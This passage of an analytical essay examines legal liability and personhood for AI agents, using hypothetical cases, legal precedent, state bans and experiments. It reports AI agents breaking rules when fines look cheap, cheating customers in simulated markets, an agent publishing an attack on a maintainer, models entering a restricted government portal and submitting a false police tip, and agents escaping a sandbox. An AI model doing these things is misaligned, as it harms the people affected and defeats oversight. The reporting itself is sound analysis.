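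The opposite worry is that shared liability harms a branch that had nothing to do with the old deals. Branch A has no memory of the parts or the machine, and the people who deal with it now may never have heard of either. But the cost of paying the debt falls on the people behind the branch, including anyone who gave it credit after the fork. The branch itself does not suffer as an innocent relative would.

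Suppose branch A had also bought $60,000 of steel on credit in June. If both branches were fully liable for the old debts, then after branch B had paid its $30,000, branch A would still owe $100,000 to the old creditors and $60,000 to the steel seller. It would have $110,000 to pay $160,000, so the steel seller would get 69 per cent of what it was owed. Capping branch A's liability for the old debts at $70,000 would raise that to 85 per cent, and leaving the old debts with branch B would raise it to 100 per cent. Each increase would reduce what the people who dealt with the agent in March and April recover.

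The steel seller could have asked for cash or charged more if it had known that branch A came from an indebted agent. The relational register that Leibo and colleagues sketch would warn later creditors if it also listed the unpaid claims against the parent agent. Without such a register, a legislature has to choose which of two strangers will lose money because Ines split her agent.

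## Whether penalties on the agent itself would work

Rules on forks and mergers determine whose money pays a debt, but not whether taking that money would change what Ines's agent does next. Courts make wrongdoers pay to compensate victims, deter future wrongs and condemn the wrongdoing, and a penalty on software may serve one of these aims but fail at another.

Compensating the buyer who lost $50,000 requires only a fund, whether or not the payment affects the agent. Deterrence requires something that weighs the loss when deciding what to do. Condemnation requires a party that can understand it, and List's test of whether the party can judge its own choices is a sensible standard. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by the bioethicist Adam Schiavi, argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness. Companies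 feel no remorse either, but their managers can be ashamed of a conviction. Ines is the only person behind her agent who could feel that shame, and a court can condemn her directly if she was at fault. Most of the disagreement is therefore about deterrence.

### Why an agent might respond to losing money

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent with any goal needs resources to pursue it. A vending-machine agent needs stock, some agents need licences, and every agent needs computing power to run. An agent that plans ahead will therefore avoid actions likely to make it lose those resources, whether or not it feels anything, including fear of a fine. They point out that even bacteria change course as the nutrients around them change.

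The same need for resources explains why, on their account, the AI holding an A-corp's master key would share access carefully. Courts would take money from the common pool whenever any AI using it committed a wrong. In one of their examples, the keyholder is a Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul, and an instance told to book one to Copenhagen asks for access. The two might cooperate, or the newcomer might spend the money on the Copenhagen ticket. The keyholder can start by letting it compare the prices of cars to the airport, and allow more if that goes well. It can even employ AIs with quite different goals by giving them narrow permissions and a little computing power in return for their work.

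Some keyholders will choose badly, and their A-corps will run out of computing power and stop. Users will learn which models ruin their companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to avoid breaking the law because doing so costs them money.

### Money after the task is done

The argument fits some agents much better than others. The instance that misdescribed the machine only had to sell it, and did so in April, so a fine in October can't set back its goal. A fine could do far more to hinder an agent that has to keep a warehouse stocked for years.

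Even then, the money isn't securely the agent's. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an A-corp's owner might take all its assets as dividends and wind it up. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, a fine takes only money that Ines could have withdrawn anyway.

The agent also has to know about the penalty. A human employee remembers paying a fine even if the employer keeps no record of it. Ines decides what goes into her agent's memory, and if she leaves the fine out, the next instance will act as if no court had imposed it.

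### Selection and its victims

Selection changes a population only if the causes of failure become rarer. An owner whose $5,000 A-corp fails can register another the same week with the same model and instructions, which leaves the cause as common as before. Minimum capital requirements and a public record of the owner's earlier failures would make re-registering slower.

Selection also favours A-corps that keep their money, whether or not they do harm. One that cheats ten thousand customers of $40 each and is never sued will outlast an honest competitor. Each failure that does provide a lesson also has a victim, who may be unable to collect compensation because the A-corp's account is empty.

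Some harms are too large for trial and error. Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They reply that registration keeps the AI's wealth where courts can see and confiscate it, and that other A-corps would have reason to resist the AI because they benefit from an orderly market. These safeguards offer some comfort, but they depend on somebody noticing the misbehavior in time.

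### Copies outside the pool

Suppose five A-corps with $20,000 each run copies of one agent, and the copies don't care which of them makes money. One company defrauds its customers of $50,000 and passes the proceeds to the others. A court takes all $20,000 of its original funds, but the group is still $30,000 ahead. Creditors could try to recover the transfers, but only after connecting the five companies. To deter the group, a court would have to penalise all five, which would require showing that they share a goal.

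Arbel and colleagues answer that a copy without money is like DNA in a test tube, because it can't buy computing power. Any money the original gives it leaves the original with less to spend. That is right about a copy that starts with nothing, but it doesn't cover one that another owner pays for or one that runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a similar problem for reputation. Their agent earns more as its record improves, and can at any moment cheat once, abandon its name and start again. In simplified form, it stays honest if

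V ≥ G + R − c − S

where V is the value of carrying on under its present name, G is what it can grab by cheating, R is the value of starting afresh, c is the cost of doing so, and S is any deposit it forfeits. With invented figures, suppose the good name is worth $50,000, the agent is handling $30,000 of customers' money, and a fresh start is worth $35,000 and costs $1,000. Cheating brings in $64,000, so the agent cheats. A deposit of $15,000 lowers that to $49,000, and honesty wins narrowly.

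A better reputation does not always help, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good name, which raises G as well as V. Deposits tie up money and make honest work more expensive.

### What agents do when there are fines

Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which models adjust to changing legal payoffs. The results of the published experiments are more mixed.

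In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a job like that of Ines's agent, buying supplies for a company. An environmental rule required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the model read about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model chose a certified supplier, for five models that reacted strongly. The "small fine" was $2,400, with an audit described as unlikely.

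| Model | Rule as a command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Rule as a neutral statement, no fine mentioned | Neutral statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Mentioning a fine made these models break the rule more often. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The models' arithmetic was correct, since obeying cost an extra $2,400 and disobeying cost $2,400 only in the unlikely event of an audit. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini 3 Flash went back to obeying the command every time. News that another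 company had paid a fine also raised the rate at which Grok obeyed from 8 to 92 per cent.

These results support the claim that agents respond to expected costs, but they give little reason to penalise the agent itself, because the models took the fine into account even though the employer would have paid it. A fine on Ines might influence her agent as much as a fine on the agent's own account would. Not every model weighed the fine in this way, since GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the command at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the fine. When the rule was stated neutrally and the fine was small, an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models.

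Repeated punishment had even less effect in a simulated town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) populated the town with ten agents running on a Grok model, which could punch, intimidate, steal and burn buildings. Over ten runs of two simulated days each, a proven report of a crime brought an immediate sanction. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The same agent offended again after 49 of those sanctions, typically within one simulated hour. Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The sanction took away nothing that Anchor was trying to get. This is consistent with the resource argument, under which a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back the agent's goal. It also illustrates how easily an operator's instructions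 can make a penalty useless. The experiment had one model and one main offender, and its designers were testing their own system.

Reputation had small and inconsistent effects on honesty in the markets that Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated with GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Four sellers competed for four customers who couldn't tell whether their problem was big or small. A seller could provide a cheap treatment that wouldn't fix a big problem, or charge for an expensive treatment without providing it. In some markets, customers could recognise sellers over 16 rounds and avoid those who had cheated them, but sellers without instructions to care about others still tried to cheat. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A seller has nothing to lose by cheating in the last round, so customers expect it, which removes the reward for honesty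 in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

A liability rule worked better in one-off markets, but the simulation enforced it by making it impossible to leave a problem unsolved. Real liability usually comes after the harm, and an agent can ignore it.

Agents may also avoid penalties by choosing where to operate. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that let agents choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents running on reasoning models joined the other group and exploited it. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, voluntary registration would attract the agents least likely to misbehave.

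All these experiments were short, used models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and included no agent that had spent months building up money it needed for its own goals. They are better evidence about how agents interpret a threat than about how a well-funded, long-running agent would respond to one.

### A $400,000 accident and a $20,000 company

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they put in. Arbel and colleagues would keep this protection for A-corps. They argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented deters nothing, and that the protection would encourage people to register their agents instead of releasing them anonymously. They are willing to reconsider, and even to accept unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners should pay more.

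A drawback of the rule is that a company can be judgment-proof. This harms the victim and also weakens the incentive to be careful, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986. Suppose Ines sets up an A-corp with $20,000 to run delivery robots. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a robot injures a pedestrian, at a cost of $400,000. Better sensors would cut the chance to 1 per cent. They would cost $5,000 a year and reduce expected harm by $16,000 a year, so they are well worth buying. But the A-corp can't lose more than $20,000, so the lower risk is worth only $800 a year to it.

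| Arrangement | What the sensors save the A-corp or Ines each year | Worth buying for $5,000? | What an injured pedestrian gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 in the A-corp and nothing else | $800 | No | $20,000 |
| Ines is rich, and courts make her pay in half of such cases | $8,400 | Yes | $20,000 or $400,000 |
| Minimum capital of $150,000 | $6,000 | Yes | $150,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for $400,000, priced by risk | $16,000 | Yes | $400,000 |

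Making Ines pay personally would require a court to pierce the corporate veil, and courts are reluctant to do so merely because a company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had badly injured a pedestrian. Carlton had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to make Carlton pay. It reasoned that if the compulsory insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. An owner with ten small A-corps could rely on the same reasoning.

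A minimum capital requirement gives the A-corp more to lose, but only if the money stays in the A-corp. If the agent can trade with it, the money may be gone when an accident happens, so a deposit with a trustee is safer. The deposit also deters the agent only if the agent cares about losing it, so the same doubts about short tasks and missing memories apply.

Compulsory insurance depends less on the agent. The premium reduces Ines's profit from the first year, so she has a reason to buy the sensors even if penalties don't change the software's behavior. But the insurer has to know which agents are risky, and a model may be too new to have a record. A single defect in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers might respond by capping what they pay, which would again leave some victims without full compensation.

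### No body to kick

Lawyers had these doubts about penalties on companies long before software could run a company. The legal scholar John Coffee took the title of a 1981 article, *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*, from an old complaint that corporations have neither a soul nor a body to punish. He described a "deterrence trap", in which a company can't pay a fine large enough to deter it. A fine deters a crime only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain. A company worth $10 million that can gain $1 million from a crime is therefore beyond deterrence if the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. Smaller defendants reach this point sooner. An agent with $30,000 that can gain $5,000 from a lie is beyond deterrence if the chance of detection is below one in six.

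Coffee also shared Bainbridge's complaint that a fine on a company can miss the manager who committed the crime. This might be less of a problem with AI agents. A human manager has a house, savings and perhaps another job to go to, but an AI manager with no copies elsewhere has nothing outside the A-corp, so a loss to the A-corp also sets back whatever the AI is trying to do.

His remedy for the trap was to make the company issue new shares to a fund for victims, so that the penalty could draw on future profits as well as cash in the bank. This would work badly for an A-corp whose owner could copy the files into a new company and leave the victims holding shares in the old one.

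Just after the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) objected in *Of, for, and by the People* to making software a legal person at all. They accepted that lawmakers could create the status, but argued that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would struggle to hold the electronic persons to account.

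The International Tin Council illustrates the danger. Governments set it up by treaty to steady the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors could not recover from the member governments because the council was a separate legal person.

Registration, named owners and insurance answer part of this objection. The rest depends on whether the agent's liability adds to its principals' liability or replaces it. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to hold agents liable "in addition to or instead of" their principals. The agent's liability shields its principals only if it replaces theirs, and a statute could limit replacement to cases where no person could reasonably have prevented the harm.

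Schiavi's example of "responsibility laundering" involves an agent built with OpenClaw. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Matplotlib code library, rejected the agent's contribution, it wrote and published an attack on him. The person responsible later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the bot had acted on its own with little oversight. That excuse didn't depend on any AI personhood law, so refusing to pass one wouldn't prevent it. Making owners identifiable would help more. Under Undark's proposal, each agent would have a publicly named "human-of-record", who sets the limits on what it may do, can always switch it off, and remains answerable even if it exceeds them. An A-corp would also have a named owner, but that owner's liability would normally be limited to the money in the company.

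### Who answered for two incidents in 2026

An OpenAI model entered restricted parts of a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, the date given by the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the government agency, 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached personal records (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Emails and texts described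 in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra too.

The other incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days after that, Anthropic published a report, which also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

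In both cases the complaint went straight to the developer. Nobody had to work out which instance had acted, and fining that instance would have collected no money. The authorities lacked prompt notice, which only people at the companies could give. A reporting deadline, with a fine on the developer for missing it, would address that. European data-protection law already gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. That period starts only when they learn of the breach, so a similar rule for AI agents would also need a duty to check what the agents had been doing.

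These were the easy cases for holding people responsible, because a large, solvent company was running its own model. If the owner of either agent had been untraceable, the authorities would have had nobody to contact, and a victim might have been able to collect only whatever money was in the agent's account.

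## Whether legal status should rise with capability

The models behind the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents belonged to large companies, so nobody needed to ask whether the software itself could be held legally responsible. Several scholars, and for a time one parliament, have suggested that this should depend on the software's capability. Simple software would remain a tool, while software above some level of capability could become a legal person. Ines's agent would then owe the $130,000 if it were capable enough, and otherwise she would.

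### What each theory makes of skill

Concession theory does not require a legal person to have any ability, since a shelf company has none and is still a legal person. A state could choose to require ability, for instance by refusing to register a company whose AI manager had failed a test. The test would then be a condition of registration, like minimum capital, and the state could later drop it.

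Under aggregate theory, an agent's skill gives it no legal status. Being good at selling does not make a firm's best salesman liable for the firm's debts. An agent's skill can still affect whether a human was careless, because letting a weak model place an $80,000 order is a worse decision than letting a strong one do it.

Only real-entity theory bases legal status on ability, and it requires little. List and Pettit's example of a minimal agent is a small robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. It has something like a belief about each cylinder, a goal and a way to act. List holds that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can also judge its choices as right or wrong. Once an entity meets that standard, further ability does not raise its status, just as a brilliant adult is no more of a legal person than an ordinary one. The theory therefore supports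 a threshold, and a scale on which status keeps rising with ability would need some other justification.

### Trustees, electronic persons and managers

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds legal title to property and must manage it for the benefit of others. He imagined a human trustee who at first uses a program to choose investments. Later the program does nearly all the work and the human mostly signs. Finally, someone setting up a trust wants to leave the human out, because a human charges fees, might steal and might overrule the program at the wrong moment.

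Solum considered the objection that a program could not compensate for a loss, and answered that it could be insured. Another objection he considered was that a program lacks judgment and would fail when circumstances changed unexpectedly. Better software could answer the objection about judgment but not the one about compensation. A trustee with excellent judgment but no insurance would still leave the beneficiaries unprotected after a mistake.

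In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" into "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution did not say how to measure sophistication or where to set the threshold. Its suggested definition of a smart robot included having at least a minor physical form, so Ines's agent, which is only software, would not have qualified however capable it was.

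By contrast, another paragraph of the same resolution held that a human had to be responsible for the time being, and that a trainer should bear more responsibility the more a robot could learn or act on its own. Together, the two paragraphs would have increased human liability as robots improved, and then might have moved it to the machine for the best robots.

Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, recalls a backlash from technologists against legal personality for AI systems and writes that the idea has not resurfaced in later resolutions. But it came up again in October 2020, when the European Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

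In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, the law professor Rhee (2025) argues that an AI would be a person in fact once it had self-awareness, agency and unique intelligence. The law could then make it a legal person, so that it could manage a firm instead of being the firm's property. Rhee adds the economic condition that the AI should create more value as a manager than as a tool. He would also allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations. American law already lets companies manage such firms but requires human beings to run corporations, and Rhee thinks corporations can do more harm to outsiders.

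That restriction has nothing to do with ability. An AI that can run a family LLC has the same ability on the board of an airline, but its mistakes there are more expensive. Bayern's LLC puts software in charge without making it a person, so Rhee's threshold isn't needed for that. Personhood would mainly let others sue the software itself, which helps them only if the software has money.

### Persons the law makes and persons it finds

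The most ambitious proposal is in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), which distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist only through law. The state creates them, decides their rights and can dissolve them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist before any legal act, and the law only recognises them. The state has no authority to withdraw their basic rights, which include life, due process and freedom from slavery.

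They accept that today's AI systems should remain objects, because treating them as persons would strain the law more than it would help. They tentatively conclude that some future systems should become non-fictional persons if they are "suitably advanced" and "suitably individuated". They argue from legal coherence, without relying on any claim that the systems will have feelings. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, which no one can do with an object, and they expect courts to reach contradictory results if the law keeps treating the robots as objects.

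This position combines real-entity theory for individuals with something close to concession theory for companies. It also rules out a gradual rise in status. Alexander and colleagues see no sense in "upgrading" a company-like person into a human-like one, since the two kinds of person have different origins and different rights. They also expect mixed statuses to fail, citing slavery, under which the law treated people as persons in some respects and as property in others. Kurki and others who would grant the powers of a person one at a time would disagree, at least for agents that only need to trade and pay.

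If Ines's agent crossed the threshold, she could no longer sell it, delete it or treat the money in its account as hers. Copying would then cause more trouble than it does for a company. Alexander and colleagues use the United Nations definition of legal identity, which starts with a name and a date and place of birth and ends with a death certificate. Nobody has worked out what such a record should show for an agent that splits in May, and they acknowledge that the literature has not settled which systems or running instances would qualify. Twenty exact copies are all equally advanced, so the answer depends on the requirement of individuation, which a measure of ability cannot test.

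AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that if capable agents had a right to vote, a single company could create an enormous number of voters. This is a reason to separate political rights from liability, as the article recommends, but the human-like status that Alexander and colleagues have in mind makes that harder.

### Why technology should not choose the debtor

Beckers and Teubner, whose three rules place liability on a user, a network or an industry fund, object to basing legal status on capability. They call it a "technology-determinist short circuit" to infer who should be liable from what a computer can do. In their account, socio-digital institutions stand between the technology and the law. These are settled expectations about how algorithms behave in a particular social role.

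Suppose Ines uses one model to draft letters, which she corrects and sends, and to negotiate with suppliers, where it commits her money. On Beckers and Teubner's account, the model is an instrument in the first role and her agent in the second, although its weights are the same. An algorithm would become a full person only if it came to act in the economy in its own interest, which is also a matter of its role.

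Critics of a capability threshold also appeal to technology neutrality, the principle that the law should not burden one technology more than another that does the same job. Suppose Ines runs a strong model and Omar a weaker one, and each agent orders $80,000 of parts and fails to pay. If only Ines's model met the threshold, the supplier would have to sue her agent in one case and Omar himself in the other.

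Their own scheme still depends on technical facts. Their rule for delegated tasks applies only if the task calls for autonomous decisions and no programmer could have foreseen or explained the wrong. Ability also helps determine which roles a system can play, since a thermostat cannot serve as a purchasing agent. Their objection therefore defeats only the direct inference from ability to legal status.

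### How far the comparison with companies stretches

Supporters of AI personhood usually start by comparing agents to companies, but the comparison weakens as agents need people less. Alexander and colleagues agree with Rajagopalan that rivers and idols can be legal persons only if people act for them, as directors do for a company. When an agent acts with little human direction, victims find it harder to prove that any human was at fault, so they have more reason to want the agent itself as a defendant. But such an agent also lacks the people who make companies, rivers and idols workable as legal persons.

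AI Frontiers argues the opposite about deterrence. Penalties on a company work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, whereas an advanced agent would itself stand to lose the resources it needs. That may be right for some agents, though the experiments with fines gave mixed results. But while greater capability strengthens the case for threatening an agent with penalties, it also makes them harder to enforce, because a more capable agent is better at hiding money and opening accounts under new names.

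American courts have heard one argument that ability should earn legal status. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-welfare group, asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, on the ground that they recognise themselves in mirrors, plan, communicate and understand that others have minds. According to Ehrett, an appeals court refused in 2017, reasoning that these abilities do not enable a chimpanzee to bear legal duties or be held accountable for its actions. Infants cannot do so either, but the court distinguished them as members of the human community.

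An AI agent would do better than a chimpanzee on the first half of that reasoning, because it can read a contract and deliver on time, but no better on the second. The case also shows why courts are unlikely to adopt a general test of ability, since a test that admitted software could exclude some human beings. Ehrett fears that personhood for AI would harden attitudes towards people with disabilities. The law avoids excluding anyone by giving every human being legal personality at birth and using ability, or age as a rough substitute, only to decide who has particular powers, such as signing a contract.

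### Bans that apply at any level of ability

Four American states have barred legal personhood for AI, regardless of its capability. AI Frontiers reports such bills in 12 states since 2022.

| State | Enacted | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Also covers animals, the environment and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Like Idaho's, covers animals, the environment and inanimate objects as well as AI |
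| Utah | 2024 | Lists AI among 11 kinds of thing that cannot be persons; under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code |

North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023), and Tennessee's became law on 28 April 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2025, which tracks the bill from its introduction). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill reached the Senate's list of bills awaiting debate in April (PolicyRisk, *Oklahoma HB 3546*, 2026), but it was not in force in September.

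Ohio's House Bill 469 is the best known of the bills and has not passed. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership post in a business or bearing liability, according to the official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025) lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and the bill was still in committee the following spring. On 9 November 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to adopt any AI regulation before the legislature's December deadline. Bills that have not passed by the end of the two-year session must be reintroduced.

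Existing bans on AI personhood would not affect Ines's creditors, because no AI system is a legal person anyway and Ines owes the money. The bans mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise recognise an agent as a debtor without a statute. AI Frontiers adds that they do not address whether AI can run a company. An A-corp could therefore comply with them, since the legal person would be the company rather than the AI. Ohio's rule on leadership posts would be a more serious obstacle to an A-corp.

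Many of the bills' sponsors want to stop firms from blaming their software. In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Representative Adrielle Camuel had proposed a law to stop anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. The aim is sensible, but saying that software cannot owe money does not establish which person does. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and notes that many of the bills share almost identical text. A rule such as California's, which removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously, deals with the problem more directly.

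The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that the bans never expire and do not distinguish present systems from future ones. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the ban, or a compulsory review if a scientific body reported an important change. Its claim that the bans close the question permanently is overstated, because a legislature can repeal its own statute. Still, repeal takes time and votes, and the sponsors would give up little by adding a fixed review date.

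Another argument bases legal status on potential rather than present ability. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the *California Law Review*, compares the Idaho and Utah bans on AI personhood with the claim that embryos are persons because of what they may become, and asks why the same logic would not cover AI. The argument may have force elsewhere, but it does not help with debts, because a supplier owed money in June cannot collect from what Ines's agent may become by 2030.

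### What a test would measure

A capability threshold for legal status needs a test, and the first difficulty is that AI systems are good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. An agent might, for example, succeed at 80 per cent of tasks in comparing suppliers' prices but only 25 per cent of tasks in negotiating discounts. If a statute required success on at least half of the tasks in a job, the same agent would be a person when comparing prices and property when negotiating discounts. Averaging the two rates would not accurately describe its ability at either job.

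The score also depends on the model's setup. The same weights can produce a different result with different instructions, tools or computing time, all of which the operator chooses. A party that owes a debt has to remain the same party when the setup changes.

Suppose a statute made an agent solely liable for its debts once it scored 75 out of 100 on a purchasing test, and left them with its owner below that score. In March Ines's agent scores 70, so she owes the $130,000. In June she upgrades branch B to a model that scores 85. If status follows the current score, branch B now owes the money but holds only $30,000. The creditors collect 23 per cent, and Ines avoids the other $100,000 by upgrading the model. She could time the upgrade for the day before payment was due.

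The legislature could base liability for each deal on the agent's capability score that day. This would prevent a later change of model from shifting liability, but it would require a reliable record of which model was running at each moment. An agent that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model may use both in a single negotiation. Under this rule, two suppliers to the same workshop, paid from the same account, could have different debtors.

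Test results also vary by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 72 per cent has about a 29 per cent chance of scoring at least 75 on a fresh set of 100 tasks. If its owner may run the test five times and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. An owner who prefers the agent to fail can run it with fewer tools. Examiners can control for much of this, as they do when they test pilots. But a pilot's licence decides only who may fly, while legal status can also decide who owes a debt, and it would be strange for a failed test to cancel one.

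### Measuring exposure instead

A legislature could regulate an agent according to how much damage it is in a position to do, regardless of its ability. European Union law already sets the minimum liability insurance for an aircraft by its maximum take-off weight, regardless of how good its autopilot is. Rhee applies the same reasoning in excluding AI from corporate boards, and Beckers and Teubner likewise divide losses within a network by how much each member controlled and gained.

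For Ines's agent, a rough measure is the amount it could commit before she noticed a problem:

exposure = instances × what each may commit per day × days between checks

With 20 instances, a limit of $2,000 a day each and a check every third day, the exposure is $120,000, more than the $100,000 in the account. If she runs 40 instances, the exposure doubles, although the agent's test score is the same. If all the instances share a single limit of $10,000 a day, the exposure is $30,000 however many she runs. She could be required to hold a deposit or insurance in proportion to the exposure.

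Supervision can be measured too. If 20 instances each make 20 deals a day, and Ines can properly read 60 records a day, she reviews 15 per cent of what they do with her money. With 40 instances, she reviews 7.5 per cent.

| What the law measures | If Ines doubles her instances | If she installs a new model | How she could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test | No change | Can rise or fall overnight | Choose the setup for the test |
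| Money the agent may commit | Doubles, unless the instances share a limit | No change | Split the work among several companies |
| Assets in the agent's account | No change | No change | Keep the money elsewhere until the agent needs it |
| Share of decisions a person reviews | Halves | No change at first; falls if the work becomes harder to judge | Approve decisions without reading them |

Money and supervision are therefore better suited to agents that run as many copies. They also suggest that duties should grow with exposure while the debtor stays the same. Ines would owe her creditors throughout, and would have to set aside more money as she delegated more. The law would have to count together all the agents that one person controls, so that she could not stay below every limit by dividing the work among 20 companies.

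These measures also have gaps. A spending limit would not have prevented the buyer's $50,000 loss, because the instance that misdescribed the machine spent nothing. A fuller measure would count the value of the deals an agent may negotiate and the number of people who may rely on what it tells them, though these are harder to estimate than a payment limit.

Ability still matters, because a limit counts only if the agent cannot get round it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers did so from inside a sandbox that was supposed to contain them. A weak agent's permissions are a fair guide to what it can do, but with a very strong agent a regulator also has to ask whether it could get round them, which requires some test of ability. A test of its skill at escaping controls would be more useful than one of its skill at buying parts.

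None of the exposure measures works for an agent that has lost its owner, because nobody sets its spending limit, reviews its decisions or reports what it holds. A regulator might know only which model the agent appears to run on, and would have to infer the possible damage from what that model can do.
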